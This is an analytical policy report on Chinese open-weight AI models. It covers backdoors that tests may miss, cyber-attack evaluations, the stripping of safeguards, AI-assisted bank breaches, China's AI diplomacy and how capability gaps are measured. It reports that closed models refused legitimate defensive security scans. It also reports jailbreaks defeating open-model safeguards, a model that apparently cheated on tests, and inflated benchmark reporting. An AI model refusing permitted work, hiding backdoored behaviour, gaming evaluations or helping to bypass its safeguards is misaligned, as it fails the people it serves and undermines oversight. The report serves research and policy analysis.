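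The episode does not refute Americans who call open models inherently insecure, although People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, presented it that way. A model can do one investigation well and still contain a backdoor, and attackers can download GLM-5.2 as easily as defenders can. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, was more careful and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to prepare for attacks by choosing and checking a model they can run themselves.

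### Weights can be tested but not read

The signatories of Microsoft's open letter compare open weights with open-source software, where many people can read the code and find its faults. Huxiu objects that nobody can read a model's billions of weights the way a programmer can read source code, line by line, to look for an instruction that sends a password to a stranger. In its view, the signatories have quietly replaced "safe because people can see inside it" with "safe because people can test it".

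This is a good objection, and models can also be harder to repair than open-source software. Software maintainers can usually correct the faulty lines and publish an update, but a fault in a model may have no identifiable location, and the signatories admit that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

Defenders of open models can reply that the fair comparison is with closed models, which outsiders can't read either. Someone who has the weights can run as many tests as they like on a copy that never changes, without the developer knowing. They can also record the model's internal calculations and look for patterns in them. An outsider testing a closed model usually sees only its answers, and the developer may refuse the requests or replace the model partway through. Brookings is right that open models are easier to evaluate, but its phrase "scrutiny by anyone" makes the task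 sound simpler than it is.

The Open Source Initiative adds that a ban would stop Americans from studying Chinese models while everyone else continued to. A law could avoid most of this problem by exempting researchers and government testers. But studying a model does not remove the worry about hidden behaviour, because someone who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger could test the model for months without finding it. Sherman, who opposes judging models by their country of origin, accepts that this risk is real.

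## The case against releasing the most capable weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can withdraw them. That reassures companies with products built on the model, but it also means that criminals can keep using it indefinitely. Dario Amodei made this objection in a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July 2026, three days after the date of the open letter. He accepts that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", but he worries about the more capable ones because their developers can do little to restrict, or even find out, what people do with them.

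Amodei's first concern is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for lasting military superiority or to repress its own people. Publishing the weights makes no difference to that danger, and he thinks the most dangerous model may be one that a company trains in secret and hands to the Chinese army. His second concern is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may well make this danger worse, whichever country they come from.

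Unlike dependence, this risk remains even if a country switches away from Chinese models, because it can't choose its attackers' tools. If Japan banned GLM-5.3, a criminal abroad could still use it against a Japanese hospital. Amodei therefore opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese models. He points out that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would protect companies like his from competition without making anyone safer.

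He wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on large-scale distillation of American models, and require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would have to be global to work, and he admits the Chinese Communist Party would have to agree to them. He thinks it might agree, at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

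Amodei also disputes the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He suspects that in biology it helps attackers more, because a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while vaccines and treatments take years to develop and distribute. He presents this as a worry that testing should settle, whereas the evidence on hacking is much more concrete.

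### How well Chinese models can hack

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, have done much of the testing. They examined Kimi K3 together and published their results on 23 July, four days before its weights came out.

One of the tests in UK AISI / CAISI (2026) was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

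The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so six and seven times.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from that one success that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated one, which had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off an alarm, and a path to the end that its builders had deliberately left. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public doesn't get those versions, so the gap between what a criminal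 can do with K3 and with a closed American model is probably smaller than the scores suggest.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had trained it specifically to find security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the model's size as 320 billion parameters, about a ninth of K3's, which means far more people can afford to run it.

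CAISI's assessment of 17 September found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking, about four months behind the leading American systems (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026).

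Anthropic ran its own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos, the model it had released only to trusted users in April because Mythos was so good at building attacks. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. If that result holds more generally, an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell freely was available to anyone less than five months later.

The security company Irregular found a much larger gap on longer attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes 13 scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route, carry out interdependent steps and recover from failures. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in an earlier or separate assessment, though AsiaOne notes that the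 tests were not identical.

These results are compatible. Irregular compared GLM-5.3 with GPT-6 Astra, which is newer and stronger than Mythos, a model from April. Writing one piece of attack code is also a shorter task than carrying an attack through a whole network, and Chinese models seem to be further behind on the longer task.

Memorisation may also inflate some of the scores. In a separate Irregular test, models looked for flaws that researchers had planted in open-source code. A model that has memorised the original code can more easily spot what someone changed, an advantage it wouldn't have with a company's private software. Code that GLM-5.3 had memorised during training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models rely on memorised code too.

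### How long defenders have to prepare

A longer gap between the release of a closed model and that of an equally capable open one gives defenders more time to prepare. If a bank's security staff get the best closed model in April and criminals get an equally capable open one in August, the bank has four months to find and fix its weaknesses.

UK AISI estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro on simulated networks and on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On "The Last Ones", one of the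 simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than a model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the leaders at hacking, so its lag on long attacks was more than seven months.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated that model as capable at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimated a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Estimates from different organisations are too rough to show whether the gap has changed since the summer, but all of them give defenders well under a year to prepare.

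Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Anthropic used the time after April to give Mythos to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is a real benefit of holding a model back, though someone still has to fix each flaw and users have to install the fix. Many flaws also remained to be found, and Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox.

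The open models are also cheap to use for this. At the developers' advertised prices, one full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. More attempts help with steps a model manages only occasionally, but not with steps it can't do.

### Safeguards on open models

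A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, filter them, ban users and fix a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. A company that releases its weights can do none of this for downloaded copies. The main remaining protection is training the model to refuse harmful requests, and AISI warns that people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily.

The Chinese models' safeguards did little to hinder testers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, V4-Pro refused only occasionally, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but never worked against the protected Claude models.

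Fasano and colleagues work for a competitor of Z.ai, but the two governments and Irregular also found that Chinese models offered little resistance. The 64% to 100% range probably matters less than it seems, because a capable attacker with the weights could remove the safeguards altogether. Stronger safeguards would mainly hinder unskilled attackers and people using Z.ai's own API.

The result for Claude also calls for some caution, given the reports in June that someone had got around Fable 5's protections. Anthropic can change its model's protections after release, but Z.ai cannot change the protections on a model people have already downloaded. Open models may not always be at this disadvantage, since Amodei mentions early research into training methods that could make them safer. He wants tests to decide whether those methods work.

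### The breaches of South Korean financial companies

In late September and early October 2026, hackers stole customer data from South Korean financial companies, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, described the thefts as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By 14 October, the country's financial regulator had counted 16 affected firms and about 100,000 exposed records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*).

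According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the American security company CrowdStrike found that the hacker relied mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, along with GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, a model from the American company xAI. The hacker used them with ARTEX, a free Chinese tool that uses AI to find ways into a network. CrowdStrike had identified two of the hacker's servers and drew on files and prompts, which are much better evidence than the style of the attacks.

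CrowdStrike thinks, with only moderate confidence, that the attacker is probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money, but it has not identified anyone. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reported that the police were still considering whether one person or an organised group was responsible. CrowdStrike published its findings a week before the regulator's count reached 16, and DeepSeek's model may not have played a part in every breach.

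The Korea Times also does not report whether the attacker ran V4.1-Flash privately or paid for DeepSeek's API, which matters a great deal for Amodei's argument. If the attacker used private machines, nobody could have seen the attack being prepared or cut off access. DeepSeek could have done both through its API, in which case the problem would have been its poor monitoring rather than open weights.

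The case also gives little support to a policy of holding back only the most capable weights. V4.1-Flash is one of DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper models. With ARTEX around it, a model well short of the frontier may have been enough. Hall reports in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, attributes much of the danger to the software around a model, which lets it act instead of merely answering questions. The banks' own defences may also have been part of the problem. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms it reviewed.

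### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The first reply to Amodei is that defenders can use the same models. Fasano and colleagues accept this about GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face relied on that model's predecessor when American models refused to help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused another team's requests for a security scan of a program called OpenWorker. Foerster adds that some AI companies give special access to researchers who study defence, but academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

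Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. A hospital may need months to test and install a patch, while an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Once everyone has a model like GLM-5.3, large software companies with good engineers may well be more secure, but small organisations running old software are more likely to be less secure.

Closed models can be misused too. Microsoft's letter says they can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted by Willison). The Korean attacker used Grok as well as the Chinese models, and OpenAI's closed models broke into Hugging Face. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites Anthropic's reports of criminals and spies using Claude for hacking.

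But Anthropic could write those reports because it can see how people use Claude. Saxe, a security specialist, is worried because criminals can run GLM-5.2 with no company watching, but doubts that defenders should count on keeping such models from criminals.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further, telling Hall that restricting American developers was unlikely to stop attackers elsewhere from getting comparable models. In Lawfare, Tom Uren called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wanted governments to concentrate on better security. They are probably right over several years, but delaying release by even a few months is useful if defenders spend that time fixing vulnerabilities.

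Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, has tried to check the warnings against events. About a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he wrote that little had changed, and that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked in April. A rush of serious flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, then emerged in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He stressed that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack, for instance, works only if the hacker can get people to visit the page.

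Black October is weak evidence against open models in particular. The Next Web reported that researchers found the critical PHP flaws using models from OpenAI and Google, and disclosed them so that PHP's developers could fix them. Still, Lambert's first check came too early to settle much. The Korean breaches became public on 30 September, about a month after GLM-5.3's release, and criminals need time to start using a new model in their work.

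### Anthropic's commercial interest

Critics accused Anthropic of using safety arguments to protect its closed-model business, and Amodei denied the accusation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). His opposition to a ban supports his denial, because Anthropic would have gained from one.

But his other proposals would also help Anthropic. Chinese developers with fewer chips and less access to American models' outputs would be weaker competitors. Testing would apply to open and closed models alike, but it would probably be harder on open ones. If a closed model turns out to be good at hacking, its developer can promise to monitor users and block dangerous requests. The developer of an open model can't, so it might have to weaken the model or withhold the weights. That difference is justified if the danger is real, but because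 it favors Anthropic, the company has good reason to want government bodies like CAISI and UK AISI to run the tests instead of asking people to trust its own.

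## What China offers other countries, and how they weigh it

Chinese officials promote open models mainly to the governments of developing countries that can't build a frontier model and don't want to pay for access to one on terms set by the US government. These officials present open models as a shared good, as help for poorer countries and as protection against American export controls.

### Open models as a public good

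In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, usually called the "AI Plus" policy. The council told officials to treat AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", to promote open-source technology and to help the Global South (roughly, the developing world) build its own abilities. It also called for "internationally influential open-source projects" and suggested that universities give students course credit for contributing to such projects.

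Most of the policy concerns China's own economy, though. Global cooperation is the last of the six areas it covers, after science, industry, consumption, welfare and government. The policy's headline target is for AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% uptake in China by 2027. The House chairmen are right that Beijing wants influence abroad through open source, but the cabinet gave much less space to that aim than to getting Chinese factories and hospitals to use AI.

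Xi Jinping gave China's offer more prominence on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. He told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source and "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*). He didn't mention the United States, but Washington had blocked distribution of two Anthropic models a month earlier.

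Discussing American controls, a writer in South Africa's Mail & Guardian argued that nobody should build national infrastructure on a service that another country's export laws can disable remotely. A university in Brazil or a bank in South Africa can instead run downloaded weights on its own servers, and "once downloaded, the technology is theirs". American defenders of open models make much the same argument, and it applies equally in South Africa and the United States.

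Chinese officials also say they want other countries to become more capable, not just to become customers. In October 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said every country had a right to "the foundational capabilities for independent AI development", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Johanna Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, doubts that Beijing would apply this to Taiwan, which is training a model on its government's data partly to avoid relying on Chinese models. Beijing would answer that Taiwan is not a country, which rather supports Costigan's point that China would put its political priorities first.

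### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. Ten of the founders are African, 12 are Asian, and the others include Russia, Serbia, Cuba and Brazil, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He told the conference the next day that a technology like this "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

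So far WAICO consists mostly of signatures on its founding agreement, though the number of founding members had risen to 38 by November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said China was taking the lead in ratifying it to help get the organisation "up and running" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026).

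Xi's promises to developing countries are more concrete but fairly small. Over five years, China will provide 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, open cooperation centres with six regional groupings, including the African Union and the Arab League, and let 30 countries use an AI system that warns of dangerous weather. If China shared the training places evenly among a hundred countries, each would get ten a year. None of the promises obliges a Chinese company to keep publishing its weights. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) quotes Kyle Chan, an expert on Chinese technology, as saying that China's AI diplomacy doesn't "have much substance".

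Chatham House sees China's models as the reason other countries listen to Beijing's proposals for AI rules. Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, thinks WAICO is more attractive than China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, most of which did poorly. Her reasons are that developing countries can't afford the best American models and had little say in the existing institutions. But she told DigiChina in July that a broader range of countries would have to join before the effort looked convincing. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam were among those that signed at the end of that month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The membership has grown, but the new members are much like the earlier ones.

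Joining the AI governing body that China established does not commit a country to Chinese technology. Cameroon was a founding member, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). But the head of its IT agency told Capelouto that the small model it is testing for civil servants runs on a mainframe from the American company IBM.

The United States has a rival offer but is more selective about who gets it. The Trump administration says it wants to share American AI with trusted allies and partners. In November 2026 it signed a declaration on AI with nine other countries, and a Chinese spokesperson responded by criticising "closed and exclusive" circles, as Yicai's *各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reported. The State Department told Capelouto that China's promises of partnership "give way to dependency on Chinese infrastructure". A government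 that is not among the United States' trusted partners may find that warning credible and still have no better option.

### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs roughly $200 million, yet many companies let anyone download the result. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper for the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, gives five explanations.

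Two of the explanations concern money, and they conflict. Publishing may cost less than it seems to, because Chinese developers train efficiently, build on one another's releases and learn from the outputs of American models. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, but the $200 million estimate in the same paper suggests that companies now spend far more. Alternatively, the costs may be high but China can afford them. Capital controls keep household savings in state-dominated banks, which gives the government plenty of cheap money to direct, and some provinces pay 20% to 50% of a developer's cloud bill for training. By early 2026 companies had registered 820 language models with the Chinese authorities. Competition among so many well-funded rivals pushed prices towards zero, and companies had to publish their models to get noticed.

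The third explanation is that free models hurt American competitors, whose income depends on charging for access to theirs. In March 2024, when Moonshot still kept its models closed, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that for a company with a leading model, open-sourcing it would "very likely be irrational", and that laggards might do it to stir things up. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, and Yang described openness as partly a belief and partly a tactic. Openness could bring in customers, such as a start-up that trained K2 further to do legal work.

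Yang's earlier reasoning implies that Moonshot would have less cause to publish its models if it caught up with the Americans. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave a more idealistic account in 2024, calling open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and saying it earned the company respect. That attitude was probably easier for DeepSeek to take because it grew out of a hedge fund.

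The fourth explanation is prestige, for the country as well as the company. DeepSeek's success showed other governments that they had an alternative to American suppliers. The fifth is that free models create demand for things China sells. Sharma makes the same argument about cloud services and chips. Kotasthane and colleagues extend it to energy for data centres, because China controls more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing.

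They reject another popular explanation, that Chinese developers publish weights because export controls leave them with too few chips to serve customers themselves. Alibaba has more computing power than any other Chinese developer and publishes the most models, and Meta published Llama when it could buy all the chips it wanted. These are good counterexamples to a chip shortage being the main cause, though a shortage may still matter to a smaller company such as Moonshot.

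American controls may also have encouraged openness by making Chinese developers nervous about relying on foreign technology. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs of this on GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted forks, the copies developers make of a project to work on it. Around major American policy events, weekly forks of Chinese-associated language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. The gap was widest around new limits on advanced chips. After the first big round of chip controls in 2022, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less computing power.

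The Chinese increase was about twelve times the American one, but it amounts to only one extra copy, or fork, of each project every seven weeks. Jin and colleagues describe an association. Chinese models were also improving at the time, and Beijing was promoting open source, so either could have contributed to the increase. Forks show what programmers do with published code, but they don't explain why companies publish their weights. Both governments had policies in favour of open-source AI before the controls tightened, so the controls probably strengthened a trend that had already begun.

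### What Beijing wants and what the companies need

The Chinese government seems to have adopted the open-model strategy after companies showed that it worked. DeepSeek received official recognition only after it released V3, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium, according to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*. Since then the state has praised and subsidised openness, and made it part of its diplomacy.

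Even so, some Chinese writers see open-source AI as a way to gain users and influence. The House chairmen quote researchers at a state academy on "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", and other Chinese policy writers have put similar ideas more mildly. Yanjun Wu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said DeepSeek's approach included "acquiring users through open source" (translation given by Kotasthane and colleagues). ChinaTalk's *China's AI Gambit* summarises a plan by a Chinese author, Liu, for dominating open-source AI. Liu thinks the internet gave the United States a way to shape opinion worldwide, and that the standards exported with AI systems could give China similar power.

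Liu admits that China has a long way to go in open source. But such writings show that people close to Chinese policy regard binding foreign users as a respectable aim. That aim is compatible with Xi's talk of public goods, because a government can give away something useful and hope that the recipients come to rely on it.

Chinese AI companies' interests only partly match Beijing's. Beijing gains influence whenever a ministry abroad adopts a Chinese model, even for free, but Moonshot gets nothing unless the ministry buys something. Xi presents Chinese AI as a contribution to countries like Kenya, yet under the licence for Moonshot's K3, a large Kenyan telecoms company would need Moonshot's agreement to sell access to the model, just as an American cloud company would. The conflict is smaller for Alibaba because it also has a cloud business.

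Schaefer expects the conflict to grow because larger models cost more to train, which makes charging for access more tempting. *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, also treats openness as a business decision as much as a political one. Kotasthane and colleagues think openness will last because many separate motives support it, though they expect some restrictions to appear around late 2028. A foreign government that relies on new releases therefore depends on several companies' business plans as well as on Beijing's goodwill.

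### Countries that build neither

Most countries have no AI company that competes with the leading American and Chinese developers. For their governments, the US and China can both be right in their warnings about each other.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held with the Carnegie Endowment in June 2026. Participants found that governments that talk about "AI sovereignty" want the freedom to act in their own interests even though the technology comes mostly from two countries. They seldom expect to make everything themselves. The American block on Anthropic's Fable strengthened their desire for that freedom. People abroad worried more about Washington having a "kill switch" than about what the model could do.

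Countries usually combine suppliers. A government might arrange reliable access to a closed American model, keep an open one in reserve and train some of its own people. Brookings calls this sort of approach "managed interdependence", meaning that a country accepts some reliance on foreign suppliers but tries to control how much, and on which ones.

Chinese companies built Tanzania's national fibre network, and Chinese state loans paid for it. But Nkundwe Mwasaga, who runs the country's ICT Commission, told Capelouto that start-ups would be able to use either Chinese or American models with the national AI system the commission is developing. Kotasthane and colleagues similarly recommend that India use models from several countries and concentrate its own efforts on applications, industrial data and adapting models to particular fields. Indian companies already have a strong reason to include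 Chinese models. One investor said start-ups were using them to cut costs by "an order of magnitude".

Singapore is building the main model of its national AI programme on Alibaba's Qwen. If Alibaba stopped publishing new versions, Singapore would have to switch to another model family or improve the old model on its own, which would be expensive but possible for a rich country with good engineers.

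An African ministry that uses DeepSeek through Huawei's cloud is in a weaker position than one that hosts the model itself. It could download DeepSeek's weights and move elsewhere, but only if it had somewhere to run them and staff who knew how. The Chinese promise of independence is real for countries that can host the model, but for those that can't, Huawei's offer looks a lot like the remote service the Mail & Guardian's writer warned against, with a Chinese company in control.

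This is why some officials fear that adopting Chinese models would only replace dependence on one superpower with dependence on another. They also have doubts about the models' answers. Capelouto gives the example of an economic agency that uses a DeepSeek-based assistant to research semiconductor policy and gets answers influenced by Beijing's view of Taiwan. Samm Sacks, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, replies that censorship varies among Chinese models and that users can change an open model's restrictions.

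The European Union's policies on technological independence draw on a more ambitious idea, a "third stack" of open models and varied hardware that would belong to neither superpower. Stanford's participants thought it could work only if many middle-sized countries agreed on standards and bought together. Each would be tempted to leave for a better deal of its own, and Washington might offer such deals to break up the group.

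Spreading the risk also costs money, because a second supplier is useful in a crisis only if someone has already tested its model on the same work and can move the data and software across. Stanford's participants found that many national AI projects had no clear funding and too few experts. A ministry that struggles to run one model will not manage two well. It may be more sensible for such a ministry to take smaller precautions, such as keeping its records in a format that any model can use and avoiding long contracts.

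### The facts in dispute

Beijing, Washington and the governments in between want different things, and evidence can't settle that. But they also make different assumptions about matters that evidence can help with:

- How far Chinese models trail American ones. A few months' delay hardly matters for translating tax forms, but could matter a great deal for defending a bank.
- How much Chinese developers owe to copying. If they owe a lot, American efforts to stop it might slow the new versions that other countries are counting on.
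- How many organisations have built Chinese models into systems they would find hard to change, as opposed to downloading them to try out.
- What those organisations would lose if the releases stopped, and how soon they would feel it.
- Whether a model can contain harmful behaviour that its users' tests would miss.
- Whether American or other open models could do the same work at a similar price. If they could, a country might avoid much of the risk from China without relying on closed American services.

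## How far Chinese models trail American ones

The most recent calculation put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best American model on public sale as of 3 December 2026. Other estimates from 2026 for leading Chinese models range from five weeks to eight months. Some of that spread reflects real progress during the year, but most comes from the choice of tests. The gap tends to look smaller on well-known public tests than on unfamiliar tasks.

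### How to turn test scores into months

Analysts measure a capability lag by scoring many models on one scale of ability, then finding when American models first reached a given Chinese model's score. If Moonshot releases a model in April that is as good as one Google released the previous November, the lag is five months.

A Chinese model rarely scores exactly the same as an earlier American one, so the estimated lag depends on which American model is used for comparison. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines the results of many tests. The first American model to score at least as high was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and was released five months before K2.6, giving a lag of five months. Comparing K2.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5, an earlier leader that scored 150, gives a lag of more than eight months. The newsletter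 writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, prefers to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and compare the lines. This avoids having to pick one American model, but it can hide a sudden jump.

The lag also grows by a day each day until the next Chinese release, so estimates made on launch day are usually the lowest.

### CAISI's method

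CAISI (2026) rated models using item response theory, a technique from school exam design. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), so the chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. CAISI looks for the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results. Because the method accounts for task difficulty, it can place models that took somewhat different tests on the same scale.

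The formula is easiest to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A given difference in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten.

In the May 2026 evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800. On this scale, a 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. GPT-5.5 therefore has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4-Pro solves half the time. On a harder task that V4-Pro solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 61% of the time. On an easy task that V4-Pro solves 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, a difference many users would hardly notice.

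To convert the gap from points to months, CAISI plotted the abilities of 35 models against their release dates. V4-Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, which was released about eight months earlier.

### Why DeepSeek found a lag of two months

In DeepSeek's own results, V4-Pro matched GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, both about two months old at the time. On CAISI's scale, however, V4-Pro scored 199 points below Opus 4.6, which means Opus 4.6 would solve about 76% of the tasks that V4-Pro solves half the time.

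DeepSeek seems to have reported its scores accurately. When CAISI ran V4-Pro on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, it reproduced DeepSeek's figure. The two organisations mainly differed in which tests they used. DeepSeek chose the tests in its technical report, whereas CAISI fixed its set before seeing any results and included two tests that are not public.

V4-Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 on CAISI's public mathematics tests, where it scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96% to 100%. The gap was much wider on PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language. V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On ARC-AGI-2, a partly private set of abstract puzzles, V4-Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

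A developer can train a model on questions very similar to those in a public test without copying them. This raises the model's score more than its ability to do new work. That probably explains some of the difference, though V4-Pro may also be weaker at the kinds of task CAISI kept private.

Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 model between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But in CAISI's July assessment, the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 61% for Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly worse than even the older Opus 4.6.

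American developers also tend to report higher scores for their models than independent testers do. The AI safety research programme SPAR (2026) compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were five percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between the two countries. But this comparison can't show whether developers leave out tests on which their models do badly.

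Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of tests matters. Moonshot published 35 test results, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. As scaling01 pointed out, 24 of the 35 tested either vision or work as an agent, and none was a serious test of pure mathematics. When Epoch AI then tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

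### Weaknesses in CAISI's method

CAISI sums up each model in a single number, but V4-Pro is much further behind on some kinds of work than on others. On a test of olympiad science problems, it scored 74%, close to GPT-5.5's 79%. The estimate that V4-Pro was eight months behind may therefore fit some users' work better than others'. CAISI also weights its five subjects equally, so hacking counts for a fifth of the total, and it estimated V4-Pro's result on the hacking test from only some of the tasks.

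CAISI's formula also assumes that every test is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI's index uses a similar formula but estimates how well each test does so.

Private tests are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair. The questions may also be less private from American companies than from Chinese ones, because CAISI runs Chinese models on servers it controls but has to send its questions to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models over the internet. There is no sign that either company has trained on the questions.

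The way CAISI runs a model can also affect its score. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI used that prompt. But for tasks with many steps, it runs every model in the same simple agent software with a fixed token budget, and some models might do better in software designed for them.
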